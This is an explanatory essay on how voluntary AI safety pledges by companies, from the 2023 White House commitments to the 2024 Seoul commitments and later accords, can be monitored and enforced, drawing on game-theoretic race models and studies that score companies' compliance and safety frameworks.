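# How voluntary pledges by AI companies can be monitored and enforced across borders

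## The pledges AI companies have made and what enforcement requires

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) to the British and South Korean governments. These are voluntary commitments, or pledges, which are public promises that no law obliged the companies to make. Each company agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and, if no safeguard could bring a model's risks below a threshold, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (paragraph IV; full text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

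Suppose a signatory's testers find that a new model crosses the company's own threshold, and the company breaks the pledge by releasing the model anyway because a rival is about to release one. The company's staff would know first, since paragraph IV leaves the company to assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders might learn of the breach from the company's public reports, but paragraph VII lets companies leave out details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information. Companies should still share those details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The text gives nobody the job of ruling on whether a breach has happened, and it contains no fine, removal from the list of signatories or other penalty.

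The company might not even need to break the promise. Signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided they publish an update with their reasons. A company that found its threshold inconvenient could raise it, explain why, and release the model, and it would be hard to say which paragraph it had violated. There is a decent reason for the clause, since the science of measuring these risks is young and a threshold set in 2024 may turn out to be badly placed. But a company could also use the clause to revise its threshold in bad faith.

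Other pledges that companies made to governments, before and after the Seoul summit, have similar gaps. How far anyone can close them depends first on what the companies promised and to whom.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration announced the earliest of the large pledges in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined last, on 26 July 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration's Commitment for AI Safety*. This brought the total to sixteen companies, the same number as in Seoul, though only nine were on both original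 lists.

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has the eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promised to:

1. test models by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system do harm), with outside experts as well as their own staff, for dangers that include weapons development, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias;
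2. share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, against outside attackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. give users a way, such as a watermark, to tell whether audio or images came from an AI system;
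6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits and the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Five of these commitments (the first and the third to sixth) apply only to models "within scope", and the scope changed between rounds. In July it covered models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Read literally, the five commitments did not apply to any model released by a company that trailed the leaders. It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant the release date, the commitments would only ever cover whichever company was in the lead.

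The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) used a different test for the September round, covering any model more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced. This was a sensible fix, since several of the new signatories were far from the frontier and would otherwise have promised very little. Both versions leave out a new model that is weaker than the company's best, however many people use it. The September text also adds qualifiers that are missing from the July one. Companies were to look for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to red-team in a manner consistent with privacy laws and contractual obligations.

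The administration's July text describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the signatories on their public conduct and found that no one had created a mechanism to monitor implementation. It also notes that the commitments outlasted the administration's executive order on AI, which a later government rescinded.

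### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul text is tighter and more structured, with eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first five cover risk management. Companies are to assess risks across a model's life, including before release (I), set thresholds and monitor how close a model comes to them (II), explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds (III), say what they will do if a model reaches one (IV), and keep improving their ability to do this (V). The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph (VI), which covers accountability inside the company. Each signatory assigns roles, responsibilities and resources to its own people. Under the third outcome, transparency, companies publish how they carry out the rest (VII) and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking it (VIII).

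A preamble adds a list of "current best practices" that repeats all eight White House headings, so a company such as Mistral, which did not join the Washington rounds, took on the same eight promises in broad terms.

The Seoul pledge had a wider geographical reach than the Washington one. Of the sixteen companies named in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), nine had already signed in Washington: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Inflection, IBM and Cohere. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined in February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and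 01.AI.

In one of the Seoul pledges, every signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can check whether such a document exists, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done so. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted published policies from twelve of the twenty companies. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no framework, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices.

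This matters more than a missed deadline usually would, because a company without a framework has no published threshold to which the promise in paragraph IV could apply. Some of the eight could reply that they do not build frontier AI, which the Seoul text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. That may well be true of a few, but no one is responsible for deciding whether it is.

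Companies that have thresholds choose their own. They may define them by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people use the model, so two companies can set quite different thresholds for the same danger. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said at the time that thresholds needed to be "interoperable", but the commitments contain no procedure for making them so.

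Other countries are in an even weaker position. Companies are to take advice on thresholds from trusted actors and share with them details withheld from the public. The only governments that the text mentions for either purpose are "home governments", those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Governments such as those of Kenya and Brazil, whose citizens use the same models, would have to rely on the published version. The Biden administration consulted both countries, among twenty in total, on the 2023 commitments, but the consultation gave them no continuing role.

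The pledges still have some value, though few of the people who welcomed them in 2024 thought they were sufficient. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, also welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

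### Voluntary promises and binding ones

A promise can be both voluntary and binding, though people often treat the two as opposites. It is voluntary if the company chose to make it, and binding if someone other than the company can impose a consequence for breaking it. A contract that a company freely signs is both. President Trump called the White House Accord of September 2026 "morally binding". Safety advocates objected that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), and by this definition they were right.

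Monitoring means gathering information on whether a company keeps its promise, whether or not a penalty follows. METR's list is a clear example, since METR can report that a framework is missing but cannot make anyone write one. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes for a breach, such as a fine, expulsion from an industry body, or the loss of a contract or market. Bad publicity doesn't fit this definition neatly. It can hurt a company, but it depends on whether journalists notice and customers care, and no one can promise it in advance.

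Enforcement means detecting a breach, judging it and imposing a consequence. Wang and colleagues see advantages in doing without it, because companies can try different methods and follow one approach across several legal systems. But a company can also sign and then do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that no outsider can verify. They also worry that a signature may give the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing.

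### The four parts of enforcement

For enforcement to work, four things have to be in place.

To be enforceable, a pledge must state a duty clearly enough that an informed outsider could tell whether a company has kept it. The promise to publish a safety framework by a given summit easily meets this standard. Almost any company with a research budget could claim to have kept the promise to help with society's greatest challenges, so that promise is too vague to enforce.

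Someone outside the company then needs information about its conduct. For most of the White House commitments, outsiders do not receive it. Wang and colleagues point out that companies never agreed to publish evidence of their compliance, except under the sixth commitment, so a company may be protecting its model weights very well without any public evidence that it is doing so.

Enforcement requires more than information. Companies will dispute the facts and the meaning of a pledge's wording, so a person or body with recognised authority has to decide whether a company has breached its pledge. Under the Seoul commitments, the company itself judges the most important question, whether a model's remaining risk is below the threshold.

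The last part of enforcement is a consequence that outweighs what the company gained from the breach, or is at least large enough to change its decision. A company that expects to win a large market by releasing a model early will not be much deterred by criticism in a report.

Different bodies can handle different parts of enforcement. An auditor might supply the information, a court might judge and a government customer might cancel the contract. But when one part is missing, the others tend to fail, as an earlier pledge showed. Around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The duty was reasonably clear, and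 the press had made the information public. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Two further pledges, the New Delhi commitments and the White House Accord, date from 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the New Delhi commitments as a set of voluntary agreements. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports no enforcement mechanism for the Accord, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring auditors. All five pledges include some duty, but none has a stated consequence for breaking it.

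| Pledge | Stated duty | Information about conduct | Someone who judges | Consequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes: eight, several of them vague | Partial: companies' own reports on new models | None named | None stated | White House; Wang and colleagues |
| Bletchley testing promise, 2023 | Yes: access for the UK institute before release | Partial: the institute knows whether it has access | None named | None reported | Computer Weekly |
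| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes: frameworks, thresholds, no release above them | Partial: published frameworks, with exceptions | The company itself | None stated | AGORA |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Yes: publish usage data, improve multilingual testing | Partial: the usage data | None named | None reported | Nolan |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Yes: four points on controls and audits | Partial: outside auditors, due by 31 December 2026 | Partial: auditors and a board committee | None announced | Duball; Stan |

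## When a rival company has reason to keep its promise

A company can want every AI developer to keep a safety promise and still do better by breaking it first. If all of them hold back a dangerous model, they share a lower risk of disaster and none loses customers to the others, but a company that releases its model while the others wait takes their customers. Each company knows that its rivals face the same temptation, so even one that would happily wait may release early because it expects another to. The simplest form of this commitment problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

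This problem also arises outside AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives the example of a driver in busy traffic who would let another car in if it were only crossing to the next lane. The other driver can promise to move on, but has little reason to do so once in the lane. Governments face a similar temptation in a pandemic, when an earlier agreement to share medical supplies becomes hard to honour.

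Many people who build AI describe their position this way. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

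Anthropic's safety framework originally committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model, if safety requires it, in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may still pause at other times, but it has not promised to.

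Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic may well be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But its promise now depends on what it can learn about its rivals, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

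### What a breach has to cost

Suppose a company is risk-neutral, meaning that it looks only at average outcomes and treats a one-in-five chance of losing $1 billion as a cost of $200 million. It would gain an amount g by breaking its promise. With probability p, someone detects the breach and proves it, and the company then pays a sanction S and loses R in trust and business. On average the breach costs p(S + R), so the company keeps its word if

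g ≤ p(S + R)

Suppose a company would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests it promised. Exposure would cost it $250 million in lost customers and recruits, but the chance of exposure is only 20%, so the expected loss is $50 million, far less than the gain. For the company to have reason to keep its promise, its total loss if exposed must reach $200 million ÷ 0.2, or $1 billion, which requires a sanction of $750 million on top of the lost business. If better monitoring raises the chance of exposure to 60%, a sanction of about $83 million is enough.

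| Chance of detection and proof (p) | Total loss needed (S + R) | Sanction needed (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,000m | $750m |
| 40% | $500m | $250m |
| 60% | $333m | $83m |
| 80% | $250m | none |

Monitoring can therefore replace part of a penalty, and the first improvements have the largest effect. Raising p from 20% to 40% reduces the necessary sanction by $500 million, while raising it from 40% to 60% reduces it by only another $167 million. A government or civil society group that cannot fine a foreign company may therefore still be able to help hold it to its word by making a breach easier to discover. But if the company stood to lose only $100 million in business, it would break its promise even if exposure were certain, unless somebody added a sanction of at least $100 million.

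The probability p is the chance that someone notices a breach multiplied by the chance that they can then prove it. If outsiders noticed half of all breaches and could prove 40% of those, p would be 20%. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove. Where a company may revise its own thresholds, as the Seoul commitments allow, p could be close to zero even if everybody saw what the company did.

R is the hardest quantity to estimate, and the evidence on it is mixed. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by the forecaster Wildeford, recounts how Google later removed that promise, and argues that companies face minimal immediate repercussions when they withdraw from such pledges. Customers also can't punish a company for a change they don't hear about. Iowa Public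 Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a third-party review that found leading companies had "quietly" backed away from some safety protocols.

Anthropic's chief executive thinks reputation is a stronger incentive than this suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies attract staff through good practices, which rivals then copy. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce.

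On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve safety. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. This is some evidence against the idea that investors will immediately punish any company that slows down. One day's trading doesn't show that they rewarded the delay, since share prices move for many reasons.

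### A race in which promises are optional

The condition above covers one company's decision and treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that respond to one another.

In their model, two teams race to dominate a market. In each round, each team develops either safely, at a cost and at a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and at a higher speed s. The teams divide each round's market income in proportion to their speeds. The team that finishes first wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. If a winner has developed unsafely throughout, there is a probability p_r (unrelated to the p above) that a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

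Han and colleagues mostly set s at 1.5 and made the prize much larger than the income from all the rounds together. With their numbers and a disaster probability of 60%, a team's average payoff per round works out as follows:

| | Rival develops safely | Rival develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Team develops safely** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Team develops unsafely** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A team earns more by developing unsafely whatever its rival does, yet both teams earn more if both develop safely (51 each) than if neither does (31 each). This conflict arises only when p_r lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), which is between about 33% and 78% when s is 1.5. Above that range, unsafe development is so dangerous that teams avoid it without any rule. Below it, the teams are better off if both take the risk, because the benefit of extra speed outweighs the losses from occasional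 disasters.

The model then follows a population of 100 teams. Teams tend to copy others that earn more, and occasionally one tries a different strategy at random. The result of interest is the share of time each strategy prevails in the long run.

Commitments enter before the race begins. Each team can offer to develop safely, and the agreement stands only if both accept. Committing has a cost in every round. A team that declines may take risks without punishment, but one that commits and then develops unsafely may lose some of its speed as a penalty. In one version of the model the betrayed rival imposes the penalty and slows itself down by doing so. In the other an outside institution does it, and the rival pays nothing. A team can follow one of five strategies:

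- commit, keep the promise and punish a rival that cheats (only where rivals do the punishing);
- commit and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others;
- commit and cheat;
- decline to commit, and develop safely anyway;
- decline to commit, and develop unsafely.

Teams that commit sincerely also protect themselves by developing unsafely whenever a rival declines to commit. Both teams then earn 31, whereas two sincere teams each earn 51, minus the cost of committing. This is why sincere teams can spread through the population. The main threat to them is cheats, which earn 61 against an honest partner if nobody punishes them. The strongest penalty in the model cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, making it slower than the team it betrayed.

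Commitments raised safety most in the lower part of the conflict range, where teams that commit and punish came to dominate. At higher risks, most teams developed safely without committing, and at low risks, most declined to commit and accepted the risk. Some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

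Han and colleagues compared this with blanket punishment, which penalizes unsafe development whether or not the team made a promise. When punishment was strong and placed little burden on whoever imposed it, it also suppressed risk-taking below the 33% line, where the teams would have gained from taking risks. Halving the institution's penalty reduced this harm but left more unsafe development in the conflict range. A regulator could in theory punish only within that range, but it would have to know the technology's speed and risk in advance. It doesn't need to know them if commitments are optional, because teams that want to take risks decline to commit.

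This result doesn't support the pledges that companies have made so far, because the model assumes that a promise is binding once both sides have voluntarily made it. The Seoul commitments resemble a version of the model with the penalty set to zero, in which the cheat keeps its 61 and the honest team gets 0.6.

The warning about blanket regulation also depends on whose welfare counts. In the model, the unsafe team loses its earnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, so "better off" refers only to the racers. Unsafe development with a 30% chance of disaster therefore counts as beneficial innovation. Few people outside the industry would accept that if the disaster were an epidemic or a large cyberattack. Counting outsiders' losses would shrink the range in which regulation does harm, perhaps to almost nothing.

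People do not play these races quite as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a similar game in pairs. Each unsafe choice moved a participant 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised that participant's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were no safer with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They were also more likely to choose it when behind, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

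The findings about opponents came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, and company boards may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment. Still, if companies behave even somewhat like those volunteers, a larger penalty may achieve less than the keep-or-break condition implies, and evidence that rivals are keeping their promises may achieve more. Monitoring would then help by reassuring companies that their rivals are complying, as well as by exposing those that are not.

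### Should pledges stay voluntary?

Supporters say voluntary pledges are quick to adopt, since no legislature could have bound all the Seoul signatories at once. A single pledge also spares a company from conflicting national rules. Anthropic, which favours outside governance of all frontier developers, asks countries to harmonise their rules to prevent a race to the bottom.

Voluntary pledges also have the advantage of flexibility, because legislators can easily write bad rules for a technology that few people understand. As a warning, Wildeford cites the American law on environmental review, under which a full assessment sometimes takes more than four or five years and has delayed clean energy projects. He would rather companies try a practice first, as airlines did through their industry associations before federal regulators adopted formal rules.

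AI safety frameworks have followed a similar path. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the framework had led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. However, Anthropic was assessing its own policy, and other companies might have acted without its example.

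The usual objection, raised by Wang and colleagues, is that a signature can give the illusion of action. Wildeford warns of "safety washing", in which a company makes a bold promise when the public is worried and drops it when attention moves on. Governments can benefit from the same illusion, since a minister who has just announced a list of signatures is under less pressure to legislate. A trial period is also of little use unless somebody publishes the results, which most pledges do not require. There is also no guarantee that the decades available for aviation will be available for AI.

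The companies no longer argue that promises are enough. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Amodei proposes legislation with mandatory testing and audits in his November essay. The arguments for flexibility are good reasons not to settle the technical details of safety too early, but they are much weaker reasons for letting a company break a precise promise without penalty.

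### Where the models break down

Both the keep-or-break condition and the race model require known values for the important risks, but Anthropic's experience with biological risk suggests that these can be hard to establish. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the danger is low, but the tests don't establish that it is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had crossed a threshold when the company's own scientists can't tell. The teams in the race model also learn by copying whoever did well in earlier races, whereas the developers of a powerful new technology may get only one race.

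The number of companies matters too. If there are only two, the victim knows who cheated and has a clear reason to respond, but if there are twenty, each may leave the trouble and expense of punishment to the others. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more players, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the experimental game beyond two companies. Anthropic's policy shows the practical difficulty, however. Its promise to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor with highly capable models is careful, so a single reckless or secretive one can release Anthropic from the promise.

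Rivalry may also be less severe than the models assume. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most of them describe winner-take-all races, whereas joint safety testing or shared profits could reduce the gain from breaking a pledge. Antitrust law may limit rivals' ability to agree to slow down.

Irreversible breaches are the most serious difficulty. The keep-or-break condition compares a company's gains with its own losses and leaves out the people it harms. Sanctions also come after the breach, and because a company can't pay more than it owns, raising a fine beyond that amount adds no deterrence. Wildeford points out that a dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, whereas a global AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it.

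Han and colleagues mention a different arrangement for vaccines. A vaccine developer that cuts corners cannot collect its prize until the authorities have approved the product, while an AI developer can release its model and start earning. A check before release would reduce g, the gain from the breach, and would not depend on whether anyone could repair the damage later.

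## Turning a pledge into terms that can be checked

The vaguer a promise is, the harder it is to prove that a company has broken it. In the seventh White House commitment of 2023, companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advance safety research, advance privacy, protect children and work "to proactively manage the risks of AI". Almost any company could claim to be doing all of this. Wang and colleagues still found a way to score sixteen companies on it and the other seven commitments.

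### From a sentence to a score

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to a passage of the original text. The seventh commitment became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. They wrote no separate question for the promise to manage risks proactively.

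Each question needed a standard of proof. To pass the first, a company had to publicly identify a trust and safety team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Adobe had described an AI ethics engineering team, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety staff, so it scored zero.

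Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question, each giving 480 scores, and the whole team settled their disagreements. They counted only material the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024. On the four questions under the seventh commitment, Anthropic got points for its safety research and for reporting child sexual abuse material to a national centre, but none for privacy or for empowering its trust and safety team. Anthropic might think its score of 50% is unfair, but it would know what kind of document to produce in response.

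The two scorers initially disagreed about a quarter of the time, and a main cause was the commitments' ambiguous wording. Since they were colleagues using the same criteria, a company's lawyers would presumably dispute much more. A yes-or-no question can also hide conflicting conduct. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment included no way to weigh one kind of conduct against another.

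Across all 30 questions the companies averaged 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple did worst, with 13%. In the abstract of the version published in conference proceedings, Wang and colleagues give the average as 52%, and it falls to 49% if each commitment counts equally instead of each question. None of these differences matters much. The differences between commitments are far larger:

| White House commitment | Average score |
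|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of AI origin | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The last figure may be too low. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero for the security of model weights, but their detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%. Either way, it is the lowest of the eight.

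A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might withhold such evidence because a very detailed description of its security could help a thief, so each of the eleven companies that scored zero may have broken the commitment or may have kept it without publishing enough to show it. Wang and colleagues think companies could safely disclose more, because at least one company had published enough to pass each of the three questions on this commitment.

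The watermark score has the opposite problem because companies that made no audio or image models passed those questions automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Some signatories also promised to guard model weights although they largely did not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate terms for companies with different roles. The White House partly did this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which give Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

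Even a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. All the companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have had good commercial reasons to do so without the pledge. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that each signatory publish a report after six months on what it did for each commitment, not just on its existing good practices, partly to reveal whether it had changed its conduct.

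### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 needed much less interpretation, but two groups that checked it still got different answers. On 19 February, the Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group that tracks companies' promises, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. A month later, when there were twenty signatories, METR listed published frameworks from twelve of them, including Meta and xAI, although xAI's was still a draft.

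The results are compatible because METR recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project asked whether it contained everything the company had promised. A government wanting to announce good news could cite METR's count, and a critic could cite the Midas Project's, which is a reason to settle the test before the deadline.

The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing. METR listed the same twelve in December 2025, and no later count has added another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, still records no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

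All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are among the eight companies without a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only in the month of the deadline, which is a reasonable excuse for missing it. But Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time and had frameworks on METR's list by March, and the excuse has weakened every month since. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that the problem is not specific to China, since the other five companies are from other countries.

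A missing framework also doesn't prove that a company skips safety tests. Chinese rules require security assessments of many public AI services before release, and seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to test their models before releasing them. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Outsiders can confirm that Zhipu has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but they know much less about what it does instead.

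A company can also publish a framework without following it. The Future of Life Institute records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but it bases this on the company's own answer to a survey.

### What the frameworks promise

METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in only nine. Nine contained conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. All twelve explained how the company could update the framework.

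In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) examined the same twelve documents in more detail for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning it did not mention the subject. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something.

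Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for the policy it replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI scored 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%.

These scores look very low, partly because the researchers chose a standard they knew was beyond current practice. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already agreed to do. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework matching the best score any company had achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another.

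Companies could improve most in governance, where the imaginary framework combining the best existing promises scored 75% and the median was 20%. Banks and airlines have used risk committees and internal audits for years, so AI companies don't need to invent them. For risk analysis, the combined framework scored only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, but it is easier to make ambitious promises about dangerous models if you don't expect to build one soon.

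Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better for helping a company learn than for letting outsiders hold it to account. All twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk the company would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying what would qualify. Most promises to pause were discretionary, and senior executives usually had the final decision. OpenAI's framework, for example, makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks".

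The weakest promises to reduce risk concerned the loss of human control over AI, where the median score was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. That may be an honest account of the science, but an outsider can't verify a promise to keep researching a problem until it is solved.

The study covers what companies wrote, so a careful company whose document lacks detail would score badly. A company can also fail to do what its document says. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

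### How companies change their promises

A single word can make a pledge optional. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards and removed specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

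Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The timing suggests that xAI may have moved the thresholds to accommodate Grok 4, but companies also sometimes discover that an early threshold was a poor measure of danger. If xAI had published its reasons, outsiders could have judged them.

Google DeepMind also made its terms less exact in 2025, again without a clear justification. In version 2.0 of its framework, one threshold concerned AI that could substantially accelerate AI research, and the company gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 compares the acceleration with "historical rates", without a number or a period. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". However, it expanded the framework to cover harmful manipulation by AI.

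Other clauses release a company from its promise if a competitor goes first. Anthropic's version has broadened over time, according to GovAI. In 2023, the company could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the February 2026 revision, Anthropic instead starts with weaker protections than it recommends for the industry, and whether it adopts the stronger ones depends on what its rivals do.

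Google DeepMind's version 3.0 similarly allows the company to justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Such clauses respond to a real commitment problem, but if every company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the standard the rest must meet. The clauses also make a breach much harder to prove, because an outsider would need confidential information about at least two companies instead of one.

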